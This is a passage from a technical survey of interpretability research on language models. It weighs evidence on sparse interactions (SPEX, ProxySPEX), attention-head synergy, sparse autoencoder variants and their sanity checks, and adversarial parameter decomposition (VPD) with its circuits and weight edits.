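Counting the salient interactions also doesn't show that the remaining ones are negligible in total. Suppose 970 of the remaining coefficients are each 1% as large as the strongest coefficient. They add up to almost ten times the strongest if they all have the same sign, and typically to about 30% of it if their signs are random. Ren and colleagues say that the salient interactions reproduce the models' outputs well, but the count alone can't establish this.

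### From ten words to a thousand

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a few interactions predict a model's output on much longer inputs, using *Fourier coefficients* instead of Möbius coefficients. The Fourier coefficient of a set of words is half the difference between the average output when an even number of those words is visible and the average when an odd number is.

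Using Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients has two advantages. A Möbius coefficient for 10 words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if the outputs have independent random errors, the coefficient's error is typically 32 times that of a single output, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages the errors. The squares of the Fourier coefficients also add up to the variance of the output over all possible masks, so each term accounts for a definite share of that variance.

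SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a tool from digital communication, to choose which words to mask. This lets it identify a few strong terms without checking every set of words. It runs the model 16,000 to 43,000 times per input. Kang and colleagues then used the terms to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. They tested a small sentiment classifier on film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B on two question-answering tasks, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP requires counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA requires combining sentences from several articles. R² is the share of the output's variance that the terms predict.

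| Task | Parts per input | Average number of terms | R², single parts only | R², with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 209 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
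| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The second row is the best evidence for a few strong interactions. Even a 16-word review has 65,536 possible terms, yet about 209 account for 97% of the variance. The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence, because SPEX used on average 37% of all possible terms for those short reviews.

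The column for single parts understates the importance of interactions. If the output is a pure AND of two words, A and B, the Fourier coefficients for A, for B and for the pair are equally large, so the single words account for two thirds of the variance. A model that uses only an AND can therefore score 0.67 when interactions are left out.

For the longest inputs in each task, 29% to 45% of the variance remains unexplained. This residue might consist of many weak interactions, or of strong ones that SPEX missed. The number of masks grows only slowly with input length, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if there is no sparse structure.

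We also learn almost nothing from random masks about interactions that need many words at once. If each word is visible half the time, all 20 words in a 20-word AND are visible in about one mask in a million. A test set of ten thousand masks would almost certainly not include such a mask, so R² could be close to 1 even if those 20 words together made the model do something dangerous.

When SPEX does find strong interactions, they can help explain a model's errors. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered this version incorrectly 92.1% of the time. One of the main interactions behind the error combined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the wording of the familiar version.

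In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that strong interactions tend to be hierarchical. When they dropped one member from a strong set, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. A search can therefore build large interactions from smaller ones, and theirs needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Around 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of their full fit on film reviews and image captions. This approach works badly for functions whose large interactions have no strong smaller ones inside them.

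### Attention heads

Butler and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on interactions between internal parts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, on multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three layers (96 heads) at a time, from the beginning, middle or end of the network. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random combinations of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions.

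Models pruned by taking interactions between heads into account did better on the remaining 111 questions than models pruned using the heads' separate effects. In the deeper layers, interactions made up a much larger share of the fitted effects, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

Part of this interaction may come from the experiment itself. When the researchers removed heads from a layer, they scaled up the output of the remaining ones to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer were present. This would produce interactions within a layer even if the heads were otherwise independent. However, they rescaled every layer in the same way, so the rescaling alone doesn't explain why interactions increased with depth.

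Accuracy can also make additive effects look like interactions, because it scores each question as either right or wrong. Suppose the right answer starts with a score of 0 and two heads each add 1. If the best wrong answer scores 1.5, the model needs both heads to answer correctly, which looks like an AND. If the best wrong answer scores 0.5, either head is enough, which looks like an OR. In both cases, measuring the right answer's score instead of accuracy would show no interaction between the heads.

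Each combination took about 1.7 seconds to test on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, it would take three weeks to test every combination of 20 heads and 58 years to test every combination of 30. Researchers studying internal parts therefore have to assume that strong interactions are few, or look only at small groups of parts.

### Gates inside a circuit

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* looked for AND, OR and adder structure in the connections of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. As the last two columns of the first table suggest, a search that removes connections misses the ORs, and one that restores them on an altered sentence misses the ANDs. Both searches find the adders, so comparing their results sorts the connections into ANDs, ORs and adders.

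To check the groups, the researchers removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For the ANDs, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For the ORs, removing one had little effect. For the adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The original sorting would wrongly count an exclusive OR as an adder, but removing both its connections would restore the output, so exclusive ORs were probably uncommon.

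The ANDs usually joined components with different functions, while the ORs almost always joined components with the same function. Adders contributed considerably more to the output than either. This suggests that much of this circuit's computation consists of adding up separate contributions, which favours an explanation in terms of parts.

The proportions of the three types are less reliable. A search that tested connections one by one found roughly equal numbers of each, whereas one that learned which connections to keep found far more adders. The sorting also puts some adders in the other groups unless the two searches return circuits of similar size.

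### Synergy between heads

Other researchers measure interaction with information theory. Two sources have *synergy* if together they carry information that neither carries alone, and *redundancy* if both carry the same information. For example, if we toss two fair coins, either result alone gives no information about whether the coins match, but both together give the answer, which is one bit of synergy.

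Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. While a model wrote a 100-token response, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the pair's later values was available only from the two heads together (synergy) and how much was available from either head alone (redundancy). In DeepSeek, instead of heads, they used expert modules, which are sections of the network that process only some of the tokens.

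Synergy was relatively high in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Switching off heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or the most redundant ones.

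These results show that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that the behaviour depends on interactions between them. Middle-layer heads might matter more for other reasons, and a comparison with random heads from the same layers would help to rule this out. The measure also leaves out the direction of each head's output, which carries most of its content. And it describes how heads predict each other's activity, not how they affect the answer. If two heads' values were unrelated to any earlier values, the measure would show no synergy, even if the answer required both heads.

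The ranking is also relative, so some heads come out as the most synergistic even if all of them have very little synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that a full decomposition over all units is intractable, so the ranking uses only pairs.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computed Harsanyi coefficients for sets of three heads in the first layer of models including GPT-2 and BERT. Every coefficient was negative, which the paper interprets as redundancy. This agrees with the finding that early layers are redundant, but here too the coefficients measure shared information rather than the heads' joint effect on behaviour.

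### Many interactions can have a short description

A network's behaviour may be easy to explain even if it has an enormous number of interactions. An OR of 20 parts simply outputs 1 if at least one part is present, but it has 1,048,575 non-zero coefficients, all of them 1 or −1. The number of coefficients also depends on the baseline. If we start with all 20 parts present and measure the effects of removing them, the only interaction is among all 20 removals.

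The choice of parts matters just as much. Consider again a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons, and suppose a unit in the next layer is active only if more than half of those neurons are present. If each neuron is a part, every set of 51 or more neurons (about 6 × 10²⁹ sets) has a non-zero coefficient. If the feature's direction is treated as one part, there are no interactions.

Weak interactions can have a simple source too. If a model takes a majority vote among 1,001 words, single words account for about 64% of the variance in the result. The other 36% is divided among so many interactions that no experiment could detect them individually. Some of what SPEX leaves unexplained on long inputs could come from interactions like these.

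For short inputs, the evidence favours a few strong interactions. For long inputs and for internal parts, the evidence is still inconclusive, because the methods that can handle many parts are designed to find a few strong interactions and would miss many weak ones. Finding many weak interactions between neurons or heads would support the pessimistic reading only if they persisted when researchers chose better parts and no simple rule, such as a vote or a threshold, generated them.

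## Do better decompositions of activations shrink the residue?

If the residue results from poor decompositions, better ones should shrink it. Handling the dominant component separately and searching longer for latents have mostly helped only a little, and much of the gain from cross-layer transcoders seems to come from shorter paths. Other researchers have changed a dictionary's training text, its target or its units. Some of these changes shrink one measure of the residue a lot, but they usually make something else worse. A smaller error also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own parts.

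### Training on one kind of text

A general dictionary divides its latents among all subjects, so rare subjects get few. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, therefore trained SAEs on medical text alone. They used layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 question-answer pairs, or 50 million tokens.

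These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Google's general Gemma Scope dictionaries at every sparsity. That could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If the general dictionary explained 70%, the medical one would explain 85% to 90% on the first reading and 80% to 84% on the second, so the FVU would fall from 30% to between 10% and 20%. The medical SAEs' latents also had more clinical content. Some responded to infectious mononucleosis or fractures of the femur, while many Gemma Scope latents active on similar text responded to words such as "often" or "a".

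O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the regressions that Engels and colleagues had used to split the error. A linear function of the activation predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, and the non-linear remainder was larger. Their formula divides the remainder by the variance of the activations, so a higher value means the remainder itself grew, not just its share of a smaller error. Specialising therefore seems to add missing features more efficiently than widening a dictionary does and, like widening, to leave the remainder unchanged or slightly larger.

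However, each dictionary covers only one subject area. Covering a general-purpose model this way would take many dictionaries and a rule for choosing between them, and the total number of latents might be no smaller than before. A prompt that mixes subjects in an unusual way might not fit any of the dictionaries. Part of the gain may also come from the uniform format of the examples, since one collection of medical entrance exams supplied about 94% of them.

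### Training against the model's output

Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's output. These SAEs reconstruct activations badly but change the output little. The toy network from the first section shows how this can happen. Its next layer uses only the difference between the two numbers in each activation, so a dictionary that reconstructs (3, 4) as (0, 1) and (−3, −4) as (0, −1) preserves both answers despite an FVU of 72%.

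Such a dictionary can reserve its latents for directions that matter. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a direction that has an effect only at the first token of a text, while an end-to-end SAE used 2.

But different reconstructions can produce the same output. In the toy network, (5, 6) gives the same output as (0, 1) and (3, 4), so training a dictionary only on outputs doesn't favor the true activation over the others.

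Researchers can instead adapt the model to its dictionary by fine-tuning it with the reconstructions in place. Suppose the toy dictionary returns (3, 3) and (−3, −3), which destroys the answer. Fine-tuning could change the next layer to use the first number instead of the difference, which would restore both answers while the FVU stayed at 4%. The explanation would then fit the new network better than the old one. That is fine if people will use the new network, but it doesn't show what the original did with the missing 4%.

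### Replacing several layers at once

An SAE can look adequate at one layer and still fail when researchers replace several layers together, because each dictionary receives the errors of the ones before it. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to prevent this by training each dictionary only on what is new at its layer. They first fit a linear prediction of a later activation h₂ from an earlier one h₁,

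h₂ ≈ A h₁ + c,

and then train the later SAE on the difference, h₂ − A h₁ − c.

Suppose the first reconstruction is h₁ + e, where e is its error. If the layers in between pass the error on roughly as A does, the later layer receives h₂ + A e. An ordinary SAE has to encode this unfamiliar vector. A residualised SAE first subtracts the prediction from the reconstructed h₁:

(h₂ + A e) − (A(h₁ + e) + c) = h₂ − A h₁ − c.

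The error e is no longer in the input, so the second dictionary receives the kind of data it was trained on. The final reconstruction still contains A e, but that term no longer causes the second dictionary to add further error.

In Pythia-1.4B, the residualised SAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, depending on sparsity, and ordinary ones explained 82.3% to 90.2%, so the FVU got worse. In Gemma 2 9B, Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers in sequence. Ordinary SAEs raised the model's loss by 1.59 to 2.37, and residualised ones raised it by 0.74 to 1.09, which is much less but still large. A rise of 0.74 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about half its original probability, while a rise of 1.59 cuts it to about a fifth.

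The method doesn't help everywhere. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in sequence when at most 40 latents could be active per layer, and the residualised ones overtook them only at 160. The residualised SAEs were also usually worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without reducing its accuracy. Because each reconstruction builds on the previous one, the fourth layer's description depends on latents from all four dictionaries, through matrices A that nobody has interpreted.

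Some of the apparent interaction between layers came from the choice of dictionary. Replacing all the Pythia layers at once with ordinary SAEs did far less damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each one separately. We would expect this if every dictionary lost much of the same information. With residualised SAEs and at least 80 active latents, the combined damage was much closer to the sum.

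### Curves and attention

A dictionary could also contain units that aren't single directions. For the circle of weekdays, a unit could be a plane, with two numbers giving a position in it. This unit would reconstruct the circle exactly, whereas ten ordinary latents used one at a time leave an error of about 3%.

A fair comparison has to count the numbers used to describe an activation rather than the units, because a single unit with as many dimensions as the activation can reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything. Grouping directions into planes saves bits when specifying which units are active. Identifying 2 active latents out of 65,536 takes about 31 bits, while identifying one active plane out of 32,768 takes 15. A plane therefore gives a shorter description if its two directions nearly always occur together, but otherwise it just combines two separate features under one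 label. Curved units could shrink the non-linear remainder if curved surfaces cause it, but they would do little to reduce an SAE's errors on ordinary features.

Attention leaves a different gap. SAEs trained on attention outputs describe what a head moved, but not why it attended to one token rather than another. That depends on a score which, apart from adjustments for position, has the form

s = xᵀ M y,

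where x is the activation at the current position, y is the activation at the position the head might read from, and M is a fixed matrix. If dictionaries reconstruct the two activations as x̂ and ŷ, with errors e and u, then

s = x̂ᵀ M ŷ + x̂ᵀ M u + eᵀ M ŷ + eᵀ M u.

Only the first term consists entirely of latents. If each reconstruction keeps 90% of what matters to the score, that term keeps 81%. With 60 active latents on each side, that term is also a sum over 3,600 pairs. A sparse replacement for attention would explain an induction head as fully as the A B C A B account does only if it reproduced the output and also reproduced the scores with far fewer terms.

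### Circuits made of neurons

The most direct way to eliminate reconstruction error is to avoid a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neurons instead and found that the resulting circuits can be as small as circuits made from SAE latents.

Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of an MLP's output, where a single active neuron adds something to nearly every coordinate. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons in the middle of the MLP, and this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also selected neurons with RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect more accurately.

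On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. When the researchers ablated only those neurons, the preference for the right verb almost disappeared. This is evidence against the claim that countless weak contributions produce the model's behaviour, at least for simple grammar. The SAE circuits in the comparison could include error nodes, which the neuron circuits don't need.

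A network's own neurons reproduce its activations exactly whether or not anyone understands them, so zero error doesn't show that the network has been explained. The residue reappears in the connections and the labels. Circuits limited to certain connections between neurons needed about 100,000 of those connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and sorted the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the answer as expected. The roles of the other 234 neurons remain mostly unexplained. The circuits also leave out attention, and the researchers concede that reasonably comprehensive ones still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

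### A good fit with the wrong parts

All these methods except neuron circuits assume that a dictionary with a better score is closer to the truth. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose features they knew. They made each activation by adding about 20 directions, with varying strengths, from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible.

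Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, had a latent close to the true direction (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

This is possible because there are so many directions in so few dimensions. Of 3,200 random directions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the squared length. If 20 such steps each removed 12% of what was left, only about 8% would remain, even though the directions had nothing to do with how the vector arose. Real activations have far more dimensions, which makes chance matches much weaker, but the dictionaries are also bigger.

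The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the failure isn't inevitable. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so that figure alone gave no reason to prefer TopK.

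A good fit doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same SAE twice on the same data and model may yield different concepts. This is consistent with the partial matches Delisle and Tan found between training runs.

Larger dictionaries can improve one score while making another worse. Shi and colleagues describe SAEBench, a benchmark by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others that compares more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every design but worsened feature absorption for every design except Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, so the small first group has to roughly reconstruct the activations by itself. This makes it less likely that an algebra latent will fire in place of the mathematics latent. Matryoshka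 did best on five of the eight measures with only middling reconstruction, but it recovered almost none of the features in Korznikov's simplest test, which had no hierarchy for it to use.

Some of the benchmark's measures are doubtful. In a later audit, David Chanin found that one of them ranked a dictionary of true features, with exactly the right strengths, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

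### Random dictionaries as a control

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with controls whose learning they had restricted. In some controls, they fixed the dictionary's directions or the encoder at random values. In others, they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

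| Dictionary | FVU | Detecting a concept from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 14.8% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within a cosine of 0.8 of their start | 21.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions within a cosine of 0.95 of their start | 30.9% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Directions fixed at random | 43.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 52.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 at detecting a concept. The editing test changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and checks whether other facts, such as its language, stay the same. The dictionaries were also scored on how well a language model could describe their latents. The one in the second row scored 0.88, and the trained one scored 0.90.

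Calling the second row random is misleading. A direction that has to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still turn by 37 degrees, so a latent that began at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Dictionaries with completely fixed directions left about three times as much variance unexplained as trained ones and were clearly worse at editing. However, a cosine of 0.95 allows a turn of only 18 degrees, and the detection and editing scores in that row are still not far below the trained dictionary's.

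Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, but in only 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per dictionary, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is no difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. I would conclude only that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that the individual latents are right.

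### Where trained dictionaries win

Unlike the editing test in the table, a harder test limits how many latents researchers may change. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the sentences about Mary and John. They removed a few latents from an activation and added a few from another sentence, trying to make GPT-2 small behave as if a name or its position had been different. With random directions, information about a name is spread over many entries, so a few changes can't replace it.

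Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with directions fixed at random did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. Training had therefore gathered at least some of the information the circuit uses into a few latents. But the trained SAEs did worse than dictionaries that Makelov and colleagues built from labels for the names and their positions. The SAEs often learned only the stronger of two relevant properties and split simple two-way distinctions among many latents.

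Chess models provide similar evidence, because researchers know which properties of the board to look for. Shi and colleagues review work by Karvonen and colleagues in which the best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their latents. Dictionaries for an untrained network scored 0.01, so the result depends on what the model had learned. Linear probes on the same model's activations scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of the board information in those activations.

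*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for steering the output of a model trained on astronomical data. All 15 beat a random direction, but only 2 beat the simple difference between the average activations of two groups. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than many improvements people report from a single run.

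### Why there is no single curve

The figures show limited progress. With the model and text held fixed, researchers can recover more of the missing features and make the remaining error less harmful. This favours the reductionist reply, because a residue that changes this much with the dictionary can't all be a property of the model. But the non-linear remainder has persisted despite wider dictionaries, a better search for latents and specialised training text.

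These results can't be combined into one downward trend because they measure the residue in different ways. The medical SAEs reduced the FVU on exam questions at one layer. The residualised SAEs reduced the damage to next-token prediction when several layers were replaced, but their FVU rose. The neuron circuits have an FVU of zero regardless of how well anyone understands them, and their residue is the number of unlabelled neurons and connections. The experiments also used different layers and different numbers of active latents, and none of the language models had more than 9 billion parameters.

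## Does decomposing the weights leave less unexplained?

Most of the dictionaries described so far replace part of a model with something of a different design. A transcoder is usually much wider than the MLP it replaces, so it can compute things the MLP can't, and it isn't guaranteed to work the same way. Some researchers therefore split the weights instead of the activations. If the pieces of every weight matrix add up to that matrix, the full set of pieces is the original network, with no reconstruction error. Any selection of pieces is still a network of the original design. The same procedure works on every weight matrix, so attention and MLP layers need no separate treatment.

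Standard linear algebra can easily split any matrix with 768 rows and columns into at most 768 simple pieces that add up exactly to the original, but these pieces usually mean little to a reader. Researchers want a set of pieces of which only a few matter on any given input.

Three methods decompose a network's weights, each building on the one before. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) introduced the idea on toy models, but each of its parts contained as many numbers as the whole model has weights, which takes far too much memory for a large network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, later the same year, used much smaller parts and tested them by removing random combinations. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), also searches for the combinations whose removal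 does the most damage. It is the first of the three to decompose a whole language model.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product uvᵀ is a *subcomponent*. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and adds that multiple of u to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions through superposition. The *delta component*, Δ, is the matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents.

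A second network then predicts the *causal importance* g of every subcomponent at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token shouldn't change the model's output, and a value of 1 means that the subcomponent must be kept. The delta component always gets 0.

To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r lies between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent can be absent, present or anything in between. VPD draws some values of r at random and chooses others adversarially, by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that most damages the output.

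Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions together to minimise a weighted sum of five losses. Two of them measure how far the output moves from the original model's, one under random masks and one under adversarial masks. A third adds up the causal importances, which encourages training to treat few subcomponents as needed. A fourth penalises a large delta component.

The fifth loss penalizes subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. For each subcomponent, it adds roughly n log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of tokens at which the subcomponent is needed. A subcomponent needed at 512 tokens adds about 4,609, while two subcomponents needed at 256 tokens each add about 4,099 together. If the first subcomponent was doing two separate jobs, splitting it into those two lowers the loss.

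### Why any combination must be removable

Suppose that on some input, component A adds 5 to the score for "her" and component B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would let us leave both out of the explanation. But the network does use them, and removing A alone would lower the score by 5. In VPD, an adversary can remove A and keep B, so the decomposition avoids a penalty only if it counts both as needed.

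A method that tested only joint removal could also fail more badly, by accepting a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one invented component for each training text, which produces the right output for that text by itself, and a final component that makes the total equal the real weights. Each text then needs only one component, but the decomposition reveals nothing about the network. Switching on a few of the other invented components ruins the output, so testing with VPD's masks would reveal the problem.

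The rule also makes explanations easier to combine. If the parts needed for one prompt don't disturb another, a researcher can merge the two explanations into one that works for both prompts.

### How much of the model the needed parts reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a large public collection of text and then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 remained in use. At an average token position, about 205 of these (2.1%) had a causal importance above zero.

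The table shows the model's loss with different parts in place. The last column gives the point in the model's own training when it had the same loss.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the delta component | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
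| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 2.72 is less impressive than it looks, because the standard algebraic method would reproduce all 24 matrices perfectly with at most 18,432 pieces. The 2.94 is more informative because it comes from the roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD identifies as necessary. The rise of 0.23 means the model typically gives the correct next token about four fifths of its original probability. The 12% of compute recovered is close to the 10% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-4 dictionary, though VPD decomposed every layer of a tiny model and OpenAI replaced one layer of a huge one.

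Restoring random amounts of the "unneeded" subcomponents lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, and restoring all of them lowers it to 2.72, so together they do contribute. Some may be important parts that the second network wrongly scored as unimportant, but many small effects adding up would give the same result, and that would be closer to what the pessimistic reading predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the largely binary importances with a graded scale, letting readers choose between a short, rough description and a long, accurate one.

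The adversarial test is much harder. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. It reached 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts makes the model's predictions diverge more from the original's than uniform guessing would.

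Some of this damage may not come from flaws in the decomposition. In a network with superposition, idle mechanisms each add a little noise, which normally almost cancels. If 100 of them each push a score up or down by 0.1 at random, the total is typically about 1. An adversary that removes only those pushing the score down leaves a total of about 5. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults. They think a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

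### Is it better than transcoders?

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs of the same model at once. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, VPD trains against the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to match each layer's activations. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD's clear lead disappeared, though it still held up better than the transcoders on an objective other than the one used in training. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to come from the training objective rather than from splitting the weights.

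Transcoders and VPD differed more clearly when the researchers allowed more parts. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given, often by dividing a broad latent into narrower ones. VPD ended up with 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents whether its capacity was half or four times the original. We would expect such a stable count if the network had a definite set of parts.

Finding the same number of parts is weaker evidence than finding the same parts, though. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that when two VPD runs on this model started from different random values, the vectors of the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism that needs two dimensions can be divided into two subcomponents in infinitely many ways,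 and only their sum matters.

### Attention spread over several heads

Attention provides the best case for splitting weights. Attribution graphs usually hold attention patterns fixed, but VPD breaks each attention score into a sum over pairs of subcomponents. One of each pair comes from the query matrix, which is applied to the position that is attending, and the other comes from the key matrix, which is applied to the position being attended to. The model's second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so the sum has 720 terms per head.

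One pair accounts for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. It has substantial weight in several heads, although researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous-token head" and this layer has an obvious candidate. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that showed it. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. A second, more specialised pair makes verbs such as "is" and "seems" attend to an earlier "it". The way this pair works explains why it sometimes picks an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence.

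The behaviour is mainly one interaction between two subcomponents, but a researcher who treated attention heads as the parts would find it distributed over most of the layer. This example from a trained language model shows that distributed behaviour can have a simple description, but it doesn't prove that it always does.

### Six parts or 150?

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with 59% probability. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents responsible, first with a test that removes all the others. In that test, six were enough. Four carry the information that the person is female through the last attention layer, from "princess" to "lost". The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun.

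With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rises to 90%, so the circuit does better than the model by an ordinary faithfulness score. But if an adversary chooses which of the other subcomponents to put back, the probability falls below 0.05%. The six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the rest of the network, which would predict something else.

When the search included an adversary, the circuit grew to 150 subcomponents. The adversary could still reduce the probability to 44%, so some relevant parts are probably missing. The researchers followed the two main routes through this larger circuit and didn't try to explain all of it.

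Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search for "The prince lost his crown" and found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which appeared at the same positions in the first circuit. The smaller version of the circuit again had six subcomponents. When they ran the princess prompt with only the six from the prince circuit, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is the default unless something signals otherwise. The small circuits can therefore be informative even though they are badly incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits probably have the same weakness, because few researchers test them against an adversary.

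### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent really reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on most other colons. They changed its u vector to point towards the letter "o", and the model began completing emoticons as surprised faces.

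The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA's side effects were smaller than the hand edit's on nearby text but larger on text in general. With 947 examples, they were smaller on both. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit is good evidence of what that subcomponent does, but not of how many others are as easy to change.

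Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a stricter test in a 12-layer model, using two common lines of code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They chose two pairs of subcomponents specific to these lines and exchanged their u vectors. The model then completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition had not been trained to allow such swaps.

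### Narrower targets and larger models

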